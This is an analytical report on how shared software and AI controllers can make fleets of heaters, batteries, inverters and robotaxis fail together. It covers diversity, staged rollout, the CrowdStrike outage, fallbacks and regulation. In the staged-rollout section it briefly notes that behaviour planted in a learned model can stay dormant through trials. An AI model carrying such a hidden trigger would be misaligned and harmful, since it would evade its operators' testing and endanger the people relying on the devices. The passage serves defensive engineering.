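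Using different models helps most when the system can absorb a loss up to a certain size. Suppose the devices are home batteries that together supply 1,500 MW to a grid whose reserve can cover a sudden loss of 800 MW. If one model runs them all and fails, the grid operator has to cut customers off. If three models each run a third of the batteries and one fails, the grid loses 500 MW, which the reserve can cover. Customers lose power only when at least two models fail together. That is too rare to matter much if the failures are independent, but it happens about once in ten years if the models tend to fail on the same days.

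Splitting the devices among different models may still leave each failure too large for the reserve to cover. If the reserve could cover only 400 MW, customers would lose power about three times as often as with one model, although the shortfall would usually be 100 MW instead of 1,100 MW.

When Siemens trains in Britain shut down in August 2019, they happened to be running two versions of their software because an update was only partly complete. Both versions had the setting that stopped the trains, so the mix helped only with the recovery. Drivers could restart the trains that had the older version.

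### The dispute over software monocultures

Security experts have argued about this since the early 2000s, when their concern was office computers. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called Microsoft's dominance a danger to society. By one estimate it cites, Windows had more than 97% of the market, so a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) could use the same flaw almost everywhere. The paper distinguished redundancy from diversification, because spare computers protect against random breakdowns but don't help if they share a flaw and an attack can reach them all. It proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government.

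The trade association that published the report had been warning about Microsoft's dominance since the 1990s, so it wasn't neutral. But the distinction between redundancy and diversification is sound, and it also applies to fleets of AI-controlled devices.

The 50% limit applies less well to power grids, because whether a grid can withstand a sudden loss depends on the megawatts lost, not the manufacturer's market share. According to DNV's shipment figures, Huawei has nearly a third of the European inverter market, well within the limit. But the 114 GW it shipped is 38 times the 3 GW sudden loss that the continental reserve can cover. To keep each manufacturer's inverters within 3 GW at full output, Europe would have to divide its 337 GW of solar capacity among at least 113 manufacturers.

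Bruce Schneier, one of the seven experts behind the 2003 report, later came to doubt parts of its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still thought monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the argument. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their settings, networks and security software, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and one system secured by experts is safer than two maintained by less expert staff. Third, two or three varieties provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato that South American farmers grow.

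Schneier's point about settings applies only partly to fleets. Office computers differ from one another because thousands of organisations manage them, but one company usually manages a whole robotaxi fleet and deliberately keeps the cars alike.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, made a different case for uniformity after the US Air Force decided to give its desktop computers almost identical software. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop they held about the risks. They concluded that identical computers are safer from attacks that exploit setup mistakes, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully, but more vulnerable to attacks that exploit flaws in the software itself. Diversity can also help an attacker if the computers on a network trust each other, because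 the attacker needs to find only one weak machine to reach the others.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls it "a very sensible defense" to keep the software uniform and have a tool automatically vary its internal details, for instance by arranging each computer's memory differently. An attack that relies on one arrangement then fails on most machines.

Rearranging a program's memory is much less useful against the failures in AI-controlled fleets. It is meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so a model that drives into closed lanes will do so in every copy. According to the workshop report, the method also often turns a successful attack into a crash. That can protect the files on an office computer, but it doesn't help when a system has to keep running, and it could stop a car on a motorway.

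### What diversity costs

Every additional version needs its own developers, tests and repairs. Airbus paid for diverse software on the A320, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues explain that Boeing would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, which it relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus's choice gave each aircraft some protection, but Airbus didn't split the versions across the fleet, and in 2025 about 6,000 aircraft potentially had the same weakness in one of their computers.

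AI coding agents make it easier to write extra versions, but a learned controller also needs data, and dividing the data among three models would probably make each of them worse. All three models could train on the full set, but they would then share its gaps.

The alternatives may also be worse. If the operator in the earlier example adds two models that each fail twice as often as the original, the fleet's average loss rises by two-thirds, from 1,000 devices a day to 1,667. That increase may be acceptable if it keeps a grid within its reserve, but it is hard to justify for smart speakers.

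Using more models also gives attackers more ways in. With three models, an attacker who wants to disrupt any part of the fleet can try three systems instead of one, but an attacker who wants to stop the whole fleet has to break into all three. Splitting the fleet therefore protects well against attacks that do harm only on a large scale, but poorly against an attacker who would be satisfied with a third of the devices.

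The operator may also get less diversity than it expects. An American who bought one Sol-Ark inverter and one Deye inverter would own two brands but depend on Deye's hardware and software for both. Robots from rival manufacturers may use the same base model, and competing car fleets may rely on one mobile network or cloud company. Customers often can't see these connections, so a regulator that wanted to limit shared failures would have to ask manufacturers who supplies their models, hosts their servers and signs their updates.

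Even truly separate software doesn't help when every device responds to the same signal, as rival companies' chargers do when a cheap night rate begins. Varying one setting between devices can be enough in such cases. Germany did this for its older solar systems, and Britain did it for chargers. It is far cheaper than developing a second model, but it works only for signals that engineers have anticipated.

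## How much does staged rollout protect a fleet?

Staged rollout protects a fleet very well against faults that soon show up in many devices, but hardly at all against faults triggered later by a date, a storm or a signal. In a staged rollout, a company releases an update to a small part of its fleet first and widens the release only if no problem appears. For a few days, until the last device is updated, the fleet runs two versions, which gives it some of the protection of diversity without the cost of a second model.

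### From the first device to the last

After testing new software for a million heaters, a manufacturer might first install it on heaters that its staff use at home, which engineers call dogfooding. It might then send the update to a small group of customers, called the canary group. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, recommends both steps. It also lists differences between devices that companies should plan for, including hardware brand, firmware settings, network quality and geography.

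The manufacturer then waits and compares the canary group with similar heaters on the old version. Without that comparison, a cold night or a mobile network failure could look like a software fault. The manufacturer might measure restarts, error messages, electricity use and calls to customer service. It also has to count heaters that have stopped sending data, because a crashed heater can't report the crash.

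The manufacturer should choose its stopping rule before the release, when nobody is under pressure to finish. It might stop if the canary heaters restart twice as often as the others. CISA, FBI and ACSC advise companies to write down the error rate they will accept, and note that companies may need an automatic breaker to halt a release. If nothing triggers the rule, the manufacturer widens the release and waits again. If it started with 1,000 heaters and expanded the release tenfold every two days, it would reach the last heaters six days after the first.

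If the rule triggers, the manufacturer stops the release and returns the updated heaters to the old version. It needs to test this step beforehand too, since the new version may have saved settings in a form the old one can't read.

### What a first stage can detect

Suppose a fault would appear in a fraction p of devices during the trial. One device has a 1 − p chance of showing nothing. If the devices fail independently, the chance that all n devices in the first stage show nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, so

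n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A fault that affects 1 device in 10,000 therefore needs a first stage of about 30,000 devices.

Doctors use the same formula in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that if none of n patients has had a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. An update that has run on 1,000 heaters without trouble could still have a fault that affects 1 in 333 heaters.

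| Share of devices affected | Failures if all million heaters update at once | Chance that 1,000 heaters show it | Chance that 10,000 show it | Chance that 100,000 show it | Heaters needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% | 30,000 |
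| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 300,000 |

A small first stage mostly misses faults that affect few devices. A fault that affects 1 heater in 100,000 will probably pass that stage undetected, but it breaks only ten heaters in a fleet of one million.

In practice the manufacturer needs more devices than the formula gives, because it has to distinguish failures caused by a new fault from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose 1 heater in 10,000 normally stops on any given day, and the update doubles that rate. Among 30,000 heaters, the manufacturer would expect six failures in a day instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect the doubling 95% of the time, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would need to watch about 170,000 heaters for one day. It would then expect 17 failures without the fault and 34 with it, and could stop the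 release if it saw 25 or more. It could instead watch 30,000 heaters for about six days, provided that the fault has a fresh chance to appear each day.

The formula also depends on the first stage being representative of the fleet. Staff and volunteers may have newer devices and better internet connections than other customers, and if a fault affects only an old circuit board that none of them has, the first stage won't reveal it, however many devices it includes. Microsoft suggests that organisations using its Defender security software update less valuable machines first and more valuable ones later. This limits the damage from a bad update, but a fault that affects only the valuable machines won't appear until the later stages.

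The most doubtful assumption is that devices fail independently. Thirty thousand heaters in one city all have the same weather, so for a fault that only severe cold triggers, they amount to a single test each day. If it gets that cold on 1 day in 100, a six-day trial has about a 6% chance of including such a day, and the manufacturer would have to run the trial for about 300 days to have a 95% chance.

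### A small fleet takes longer to test

Robotaxi companies have far fewer devices to test on. According to NHTSA, the 12 citations in Waymo's school-bus recall were issued between 25 September and 14 November 2025. With 3,067 cars affected, that is about one citation per 13,000 car-days (a car-day is one car in service for one day). A 95% chance of seeing at least one citation would therefore take about 39,000 car-days, which is about 130 days for a first stage of 300 cars and almost 13 days even for the whole fleet.

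Waymo's cars record what they do, so the company doesn't have to rely on police citations. If those recordings revealed ten violations for every citation, 300 cars would need only 13 days. But a person or program has to be looking for that kind of violation. Computer crashes are easy to count, while a car that sets off too early behind a school bus may be driving smoothly. Learned controllers probably make many mistakes while driving smoothly, so counting computer crashes and error messages would be a poor way to monitor a new driving model.

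### CrowdStrike's missing stages

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released an update that made Windows computers crash. The company had a staged rollout in place, but this update didn't go through it. The update contained new detection rules for Falcon, CrowdStrike's software that runs deep inside the operating system to detect attacks. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, though many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

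CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. A new feature for detecting attacks took 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every set of rules for the feature had a wildcard in the 21st place, which matches anything, so Falcon never had to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new sets, one of which had a specific criterion in that place. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list in memory and crashed, which crashed Windows too.

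Several checks had missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's tests of the feature also used a wildcard for the last input, and the program that validated new rules was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 inputs.

No early stage caught the fault because CrowdStrike had two update channels. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of Falcon went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sent detection rules separately so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. It classed them as configuration data rather than code, and relied on its validator and on the success of four earlier sets for the same feature. Customers who kept an older version of Falcon could not delay the rules in the same way.

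Falcon's AI models were part of the staged releases, but a file of ordinary settings, which was not, crashed the computers. An operator of AI-controlled devices could easily make the same mistake by testing each new driving model for weeks but sending map changes or speed limits to every car within minutes.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. By then the update had reached an average of about 109,000 of the affected machines a minute, and withdrawing it didn't revive computers that had already crashed. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online again.

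Releasing the rules first to a few dozen varied computers and waiting briefly would almost certainly have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. Falcon crashed the next time Windows sent it a notification of the relevant kind, so the fault would have appeared quickly on most machines that loaded the rules. The outage is therefore the best available argument for staging, but it is also about the easiest kind of failure for staging to catch.

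CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. It also corrected the number of inputs, made Falcon check the length of its list before reading from it, and began testing every new set of rules instead of only the first for each feature. Its *One Year Later* (2025) adds that Falcon can now detect when a computer keeps crashing and move it into a safe mode. Customers can set different schedules for test machines and critical ones, or lock a system to particular rules. The company doesn't say how many faulty updates the new stages have stopped, so it is hard to judge how much they have helped with faults subtler than a crash.

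Letting customers choose when to install an update also has a limit, because waiting protects a customer only if others install it first. If every hospital, airline and bank waited a week after release, any fault in the update would appear in all of them a week later.

### Faults that stay hidden until later

On 29 February 2024, self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped accepting cards because their payment software couldn't handle the date. The supplier, Invenco, confirmed a "leap year glitch" and said it was only in the New Zealand code (Craymer, 2024, *'Leap year glitch' shuts some New Zealand fuel pumps*). Several competing fuel brands used that software, so drivers couldn't count on a rival's pump working.

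Gower (2024) reports in *February 29* that the card machines were down for more than ten hours. One fuel company said its supplier was testing a possible fix around midday, but the pumps didn't come back until about 7 pm. Some drivers could still pay through an app or at an indoor terminal, so unstaffed stations were hit hardest.

The owner of one station told Gower that a new system had been introduced the year before. If so, even a very slow rollout would not have helped. The software could have run for months on every pump in the country without failing, and the 3/n rule would have given a very low upper bound on the failure rate. But the rule is valid only if the chance of failure stays the same after the trial, and here it was zero until midnight and close to one after that. Setting a test pump's clock forward to 29 February would probably have revealed the fault in minutes.

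Engineers can test dates this way because they know which ones are coming. Rare weather and emergencies are harder to test, since nobody can list every combination of flood, blackout and blocked road. A driving model could pass every stage of a rollout in a dry month and then fail in the first big storm, when every car has it. Simulation and old recordings help, but only with events that somebody thought to include. Spreading the first stage across many cities also helps, because one of them may have a storm before the rest of the fleet gets the model.

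Other faults appear only after most of the fleet has changed. Suppose the heater update makes every heater start at half past midnight, when electricity becomes cheap. The first 1,000 heaters add 3 MW to the grid's load, which nobody notices. At 100,000 heaters the jump is 300 MW, still within a large grid's reserves. The final stage adds another 2,700 MW at once. Each heater works correctly throughout, so measurements of individual heaters show nothing wrong.

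Before widening the release, the manufacturer can find this fault by measuring the group's combined load every minute and multiplying the first jump by 1,000. It can also expand the release in smaller steps near the end. Expanding tenfold at each stage works for faults inside devices, but it is risky when the devices share a resource with fixed capacity, such as a grid's reserve or a robotaxi company's remote assistants.

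A staged rollout can also cause problems, because old and new versions have to work together while it lasts. For example, a warehouse robot on the new software may send messages that robots on the old software misread.

Staged rollout protects least against deliberate sabotage. Hostile code, or behaviour planted in a learned model, can stay inactive during a trial, and the health measurements will then be normal because the devices are behaving normally. An intruder who controls the release system might also skip the stages. CISA, FBI and ACSC therefore want companies to include the release process when they assess threats to a product. Reviewing the code and limiting who can approve a release protect against sabotage better than a longer trial does.

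### When waiting is the greater risk

A slow rollout leaves most of the fleet without the repair. Attackers can also study a security repair to find the flaw it corrects, as CISA, FBI and ACSC warn. Sending the repair to the first 1,000 devices may therefore put the others in more danger than before.

Suppose attackers are hijacking 1 in 1,000 unrepaired heaters each day, and the repair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling every heater that receives it. Releasing it to everyone at once costs an average of 1,000 heaters. A steady rollout over 14 days would almost certainly catch a fault that severe, but it leaves half the fleet unrepaired on average, so attackers hijack about 7,000 heaters. A one-day rollout costs about 500. If a hijacked heater is as bad as a disabled one, staging is worthwhile as long as

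days of rollout < 2 × chance that the repair disables the fleet ÷ share of unrepaired devices hijacked per day.

With these numbers, the limit is two days. If attackers were hijacking only 1 heater in 100,000 a day, the limit would be 200 days, and the manufacturer would not need to hurry.

The averages make immediate release look better than it is, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all million heaters has the same average as the certain loss of 1,000. In a cold winter, losing them all at once would be far worse. But an attacker may also save up hijacked heaters and switch them all together. Either way, when a flaw is urgent, it is usually better to shorten the stages than to skip them, since the most destructive faults tend to appear soonest. Releasing CrowdStrike's faulty update to a few hundred devices for an hour would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

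Waymo seems to roll out restrictions faster than software fixes. Its fixes for school buses and construction zones each took nearly two weeks to reach every car, while the restrictions it imposed after the flooding incident reached them all the same day.

Sending a restriction faster than new driving software makes sense, because a car that avoids wet roads loses passengers but is unlikely to hit anybody. However, the restriction also changes settings across the whole fleet within hours, so an error in it could take every car out of service. Waymo presumably checks these changes, but CrowdStrike also checked its detection rules, and a faulty update still got through. A sensible compromise would be to let restrictions skip the long waiting periods but still send them to a few parked cars first.

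### What officials and operators have published

Voluntary guidance from CISA, the FBI and ACSC supports staged rollout but doesn't fix the number of devices or the length of internal trials. The agencies say these will vary, and that each company should set its own standards and adjust them after every release. They discourage customers from routinely staying on older versions, which may lack security fixes, and want manufacturers to earn trust by releasing updates more carefully. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google contributed to the guidance, which is mainly for makers of laptop, phone and cloud software.

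Microsoft requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, in rings, and to monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). This covers security products for Windows, not cars or heaters, but it shows that the owner of a platform can impose staged rollout on other companies without a law.

Waymo has published more about its releases than most operators of AI-controlled fleets. According to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company repeats its full safety review before any major change, including software updates that affect safety. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the review's twelve criteria, which include predicted collisions, cybersecurity and how often cars stop where they shouldn't. Specialists report on each criterion, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation,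 and a safety board decides whether and how to release the software.

The board can spread a release over time and across cities, following a plan fixed in advance, with extra monitoring at the start. It can also cap the miles the fleet may drive on the new software and decide how to divide them among cities. If the fleet reached a cap of one million miles without a serious crash, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that the rate of such crashes is below three per million miles. Waymo can suspend all or part of its service if something goes wrong, and Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a release before.

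They give no targets and don't say how many cars get a release first, how long Waymo waits or what would stop the release. They argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Until that happens, outsiders can't work out which faults Waymo's first stage is large enough to detect.

Several of the criteria also compare rates, such as collisions per million miles or time spent stopped for a given amount of driving. These rates are good measures of how safe an average mile is, but they don't distinguish between 800 cars that each stop once over a year and 800 cars that all stop on one evening. Waymo separately reviews whether it is ready to manage incidents, which may cover simultaneous stops, but its cars blocked streets in San Francisco about half a year after it published the criteria. Amazon and Baidu have disclosed less about how they release new software.

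## What limits the harm when a shared controller fails?

The ability of devices to run safely without their shared controller limits the harm most, and spare capacity around them can absorb some of the rest. German wind turbines and Polish solar farms kept generating after attackers cut their connections, because they didn't need outside instructions to run. But manufacturers usually put the same safeguard on every device, so it can also fail on all of them. Governments have begun to regulate the remote control of cars and energy devices, but none of the main rules caps how much one operator or model may control.

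Each safeguard works against some routes to correlated failure better than others.

| Safeguard | Same model meets the same kind of input | Bad update or command | Loss of a shared service | Same reaction to one signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running without the cloud | No | Only if the update can't change the fallback | Yes | No |
| Limits built into the device | If the mistake would cross a limit | If the command would cross a limit | No | Sometimes, but a shared limit can also cause it |
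| An independent stop or override | If somebody notices in time | If the update can't reach the stop | Only if it lets people operate the device by hand | Rarely fast enough |
| Spare capacity | Up to its size | Up to its size | Up to its size | Up to its size |

### Running without the cloud

Suppose a cloud service that schedules a million 3-kW heaters goes down while 40% of them are running, drawing 1,200 MW in total. What happens next depends on what the heaters are set to do when they lose the service.

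| Fallback | Sudden change in load | Effect in the homes |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Falls by 1,200 MW | Cold until the service returns |
| Switch on | Rises by 1,800 MW | Too hot |
| Stay on or off, as before | None | Some too hot, others cold |
| Follow the home's thermostat | Usually small | Normal, but perhaps a higher bill |

A rise of 1,800 MW is well above the 1,000 MW of automatic back-up that Britain's grid operator held in August 2019. The thermostat is clearly the best fallback unless the service was holding the heaters off when it failed, in which case nearly all of them would start together.

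Fallbacks seldom run, so a fault in one can go unnoticed for years. A manufacturer can look for such faults by deliberately disconnecting a few devices. It also has to plan for all the devices reconnecting when the service returns. A million heaters that each try to log in every ten seconds send 100,000 requests a second, which may bring the service down again. The usual remedy is to make each device wait longer after every failed attempt, with some random variation, much as random restart delays spread out the load on the grid.

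A car needs a more capable fallback than a heater, because it may be in the fast lane when it loses contact, as some were in Wuhan. China has since moved to require one. CCTV News's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that regulators approved a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721—2026, on 30 July 2026, due to take effect on 1 July 2027. Sun Hang, who helped draft it, explains in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026) that a level 4 car in difficulty must aim to reach a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic, and stop there. For level 3 cars, whose drivers must be ready to take over, the aim is to reach the roadside.

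According to 数智研究社, the June draft also required cars to rely on their onboard systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails. That clause doesn't appear in published summaries of the final standard. But a car that needed a working connection to get out of traffic would have trouble meeting the rest of the standard.

The standard also requires a car to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person, and independent laboratories will test cars on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The summaries describe these as tests of individual vehicles and don't mention a whole fleet losing its connection. If a hundred cars that had passed every test lost their connection at once, they could still compete for the same few places to pull over.

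### Limits that no remote command can change

A heater's thermal cut-out opens the circuit when the heater gets too hot, whatever the controller's command. A fuse also works regardless of the controller's commands, as does a small separate program that the update channel can't overwrite. These limits can contain the harm from a model's mistake, a bad update or a hostile command without anyone having to identify the cause.

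Most existing limits protect the device and its owner rather than the grid. To protect the grid, engineers would have to limit how fast each device can change its power. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each took at least five minutes to reach full power, their combined load could rise by no more than 140 MW a minute. The power flowing through Britain's undersea cables once changed about twice as fast, which pushed the grid's frequency just outside its operating limits. But a limit like this would prevent some chargers from earning money by helping the grid within seconds.

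The manufacturer cannot remotely correct a fixed limit that turns out to be wrong. Germany's 50.2 hertz rule was such a limit, and correcting it meant modifying about 200,000 installations. Engineers should therefore reserve fixed limits for things they are sure about, and vary the values between devices where they can.

Some safeguards look independent but can be switched off remotely. When Tesla's cars began braking for no reason in 2021, the company turned off their automatic emergency braking over the air. This was a sensible response to a dangerous fault, but an intruder with the same access could presumably have done it too.

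### A separate way to stop

An emergency stop is useful only if it works when the controller has failed. Suppose a controller fails on 1 day in 1,000, and the stop fails 1 time in 100 when somebody needs it. If these failures are independent, both happen on the same day about once in 274 years. But if a tenth of the controller's failures come from a network fault that also disables the stop, both happen on the same day about once in 25 years.

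An emergency stop also has to be quick enough. A homeowner can unplug a misbehaving heater, but a million homeowners can't do so in the 25 seconds that grid frequency took to fall to 49.1 hertz in August 2019. One command could switch off the whole fleet in time, but it would be another shared controller, and using it by mistake or with hostile intent would cause the kind of failure it is meant to end. It is safer to let many people each stop a few devices, for example by giving warehouse staff a button for their own floor. Some devices should not simply stop, because switching off something like a city's heating in January could do more harm than the original fault.

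Regulators can also order a company to stop, but this takes days. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways six days after three cars entered a closed lane. The American recall system lets NHTSA investigate whether a manufacturer's fix worked, so it suits faults that recur. It does little to limit harm in the first hour of a sudden failure, and it doesn't limit how many cars may run the same software.

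### Spare capacity that depends on the same controller

Grid reserves, extra remote assistants and spare tow trucks help regardless of why the devices failed, so nobody has to predict the cause. But they cost money every day, and they stop helping once the failure exceeds their capacity.

On the grid, the failed controller may also run some of the reserve. Britain wants 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand from homes and businesses by 2030, up from 2.5 GW in 2023, according to *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation by the country's energy department, DESNZ. If one aggregator's platform ran 500 MW of chargers and 500 MW of batteries that the grid operator counted as reserve, a single fault could start all the chargers and disable the batteries meant to offset them. DESNZ recognises part of this danger, warning that an attack on a control platform could stop flexible devices from responding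 when the grid needs them.

### Preparing the power lines

Extra generation doesn't help if the lines can't carry it to where demand has risen. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2019) describes how to set the output of power stations in advance so that a sudden change in demand won't overload any line. MAD stands for manipulation of demand, the kind of attack the same researchers had simulated a year earlier.

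When demand jumps, generators raise their output automatically within seconds, before the operator can intervene. Each generator's share of the increase depends on its droop, R, a setting that determines how strongly it responds to a change in frequency:

generator's share = (1/R) ÷ (sum of 1/R for all generators).

Since the operator knows these shares, it can calculate how much the flow on a given line would change for each extra megawatt of demand at each place. If s is that change and d is the most that demand at the place could rise or fall, then

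largest change on the line = sum of |s| × d over all places.

The operator then does its usual daily search for the cheapest way to meet demand, but leaves enough room on every line for the possible change in flow. For example, if the flow on a 500 MW line could change by 60 MW, the operator plans to send no more than 440 MW along it.

The formula holds only while every generator has room to provide its full share. Soltan and colleagues' SAFE algorithm guarantees this by holding back some capacity at each one, which is quick to calculate but expensive. Their IMMUNE algorithm lets some generators reach their maximum. It finds the cheapest plan, checks the worst case for each line, lowers the limit on any line that would overload, and repeats until no line would.

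The operator has to estimate how large the change could be but does not have to predict its cause, so the method should work equally well whether a faulty update or an intruder switches on the heaters.

Soltan and colleagues tested it on small standard grids. One was a model of the New England grid with 39 connection points and a normal operating cost of $41,264 an hour.

| Largest change in demand covered | Extra cost with SAFE | Extra cost with IMMUNE |
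|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 6% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 7% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 8% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| 9% | No solution | 5.3% |

Covering a change of 8% with IMMUNE costs $1,130 an hour, 15 times as much as covering 5%. That would be nearly $10 million a year if demand stayed the same. An operator can also let lines overload briefly if it has first checked that adjusting the generators over the following minutes would clear the overloads. Even then, the New England model could not handle every possible change above 9.6%.

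Results for other grids were very different. A model with 30 connection points could cover a 22% change at no extra cost. For one with 14 points, the researchers had to assume the line capacities, and the largest change it could handle was 21% under one assumption and 115% under another. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a real grid can handle, and its operator would need to repeat the calculation with its own data.

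The method assumes that the grid already has enough inertia and reserve to keep frequency stable. It also uses a simplified power-flow model that ignores voltage, so it would not have addressed the voltage problems behind the Iberian blackout. A well-run grid may already have much of the spare line capacity it needs, since a 10% rise in demand overloaded no additional lines in Huang and colleagues' larger model. The method is probably best used on days when the lines are already heavily loaded, which would also avoid paying for it all year.

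### Britain's 300-megawatt threshold

Britain is preparing to regulate some shared controllers because of their size. Clause 6 of the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would classify large load controllers as operators of an essential service. These are companies, such as aggregators and charging networks, that can remotely control at least 300 MW of chargers, electric cars, electric heating or batteries. They would have to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents.

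DESNZ would count the rated capacity of every device a company can control, even if the devices never all run together. A company would reach the 300 MW threshold with 6,000 public chargers of 50 kW, or with 100,000 of the heaters in the earlier example. The government expects the rule to cover about 11 companies in its first year and to cost businesses around £40 million over ten years. It chose the threshold with the grid operator, because a compromised controller of that size could affect a grid already in difficulty. The rule would set no upper limit on the capacity a company can control, as long as the company meets the duties.

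The rule can apply to companies other than the one whose name is on the app. If several small aggregators use one platform, it also covers the platform's owner, provided the owner can alter their signals, has their permission to do so and reaches 300 MW itself. But a manufacturer that only sends software updates is outside the rule, even though DESNZ lists tampered updates among the main risks. The department expects load controllers to check their suppliers, and the bill would let regulators designate some of them as critical, so this gap may be smaller than it looks.

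*Large load controllers* (2026), a government factsheet, describes a hypothetical case in which malware disables a 500 MW controller and causes a sudden drop in demand. It suggests that early notification could have helped the grid operator intervene faster. That seems optimistic, because the bill allows 24 hours for a first report, and the August 2019 disturbance on Britain's grid was over in five minutes. Better security beforehand, which the factsheet also mentions, would help more.

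The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords will return to the bill on 7 December. DESNZ's consultation dates the new regime to autumn 2027 in one place and to 2028 at the earliest in another. It proposes that companies fully meet its security profile by the end of 2029. The slow timetable is easier to defend because DESNZ knows of no real cyberattack on a load controller anywhere.

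In August 2026 the UK government also raised the possibility of banning essential services from buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). The EU has been debating a similar question for some time, mainly over solar inverters.

### The dispute over foreign inverters

Chinese manufacturers have supplied the inverters for more than 220 GW of Europe's solar capacity and can often reach them over the internet. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) quotes Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council as saying that control of roughly 10 GW would be enough for major disruption. DNV put the threshold at 3 GW. Podewils represents European factories that would gain from restrictions, and DW gives no calculation behind his estimate. DW also cites a 2025 Reuters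 report that American officials had found rogue communication devices in some Chinese inverters. Nobody is known to have used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

In PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks?*, Sungrow, the second-largest supplier in DNV's figures, says that independent experts regularly test its products and that its servers are in Frankfurt, so all data stays in the EU. Keeping data in the EU is a good answer to privacy concerns, but a server in Frankfurt can still pass on a command from elsewhere. The industry's stronger argument is that remote access is routinely used for work such as maintenance, security repairs and stabilising the grid. Without it, many of those jobs would require a site visit by a technician.

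Replacing the inverters would be slow and unpopular. About 80% of new European solar systems use Chinese inverters. Podewils believes European factories could meet the demand within a couple of months, and a Commission official estimates that the price would be about 2% higher. PV Tech reports losses and job cuts at many non-Chinese manufacturers, which could mean idle production lines or a shortage of trained staff. Lithuania applied its restrictions only to systems of 100 kW and above. Uri Sadot, who leads SolarPower Europe's work on digitisation and runs a security consultancy, says this was to spare thousands of homeowners from replacing their inverters in an election year.

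Switching to a European supplier protects against a hostile foreign government, but not against an ordinary mistake. Sadot recalls that a bad update from Sungrow took down around 800 energy storage systems in 2023. A European company could make the same error. Podewils himself says all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch".

One option Sadot describes is to leave the inverters in place but connect them to the internet only through a local controller, a separate device on the site. If it blocked sudden shutdowns but allowed approved repairs, it would protect against faults and attacks from any country. However, the local controllers would also need updates, and if one company made most of them, Europe would have a new shared controller.

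The EU's measures so far are narrower. In May 2026 the European Commission confirmed that projects can't use EU money to buy Chinese inverters. As DW points out, the ban doesn't apply to purchases by member states, and inverters already in use can stay. The Commission has also proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to give itself more power to keep Chinese companies out of critical infrastructure.

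SolarPower Europe wants a mandatory security standard for solar power and would allow control of large groups of small systems only from places with security equivalent to the EU's. It suggests introducing this through the EU's cybersecurity code for electricity or a new fast-track procedure. Under its proposal, companies that the authorities considered high-risk could stay in the market if they developed a technical solution that the authorities approved and monitored.

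### Does any rule cap the size of a fleet?

None of these measures limits how much physical capacity one operator or one model may control. China came closest with its temporary pause on new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage, but the pause applied to large and small fleets alike.

Sadot told PV Tech about discussions of a rule that would bar systems above a certain size from connecting to the European grid if they had weak login security or a link to a data centre elsewhere in the world. As he describes it, the rule would not limit how many gigawatts a manufacturer with good security and European servers could control.

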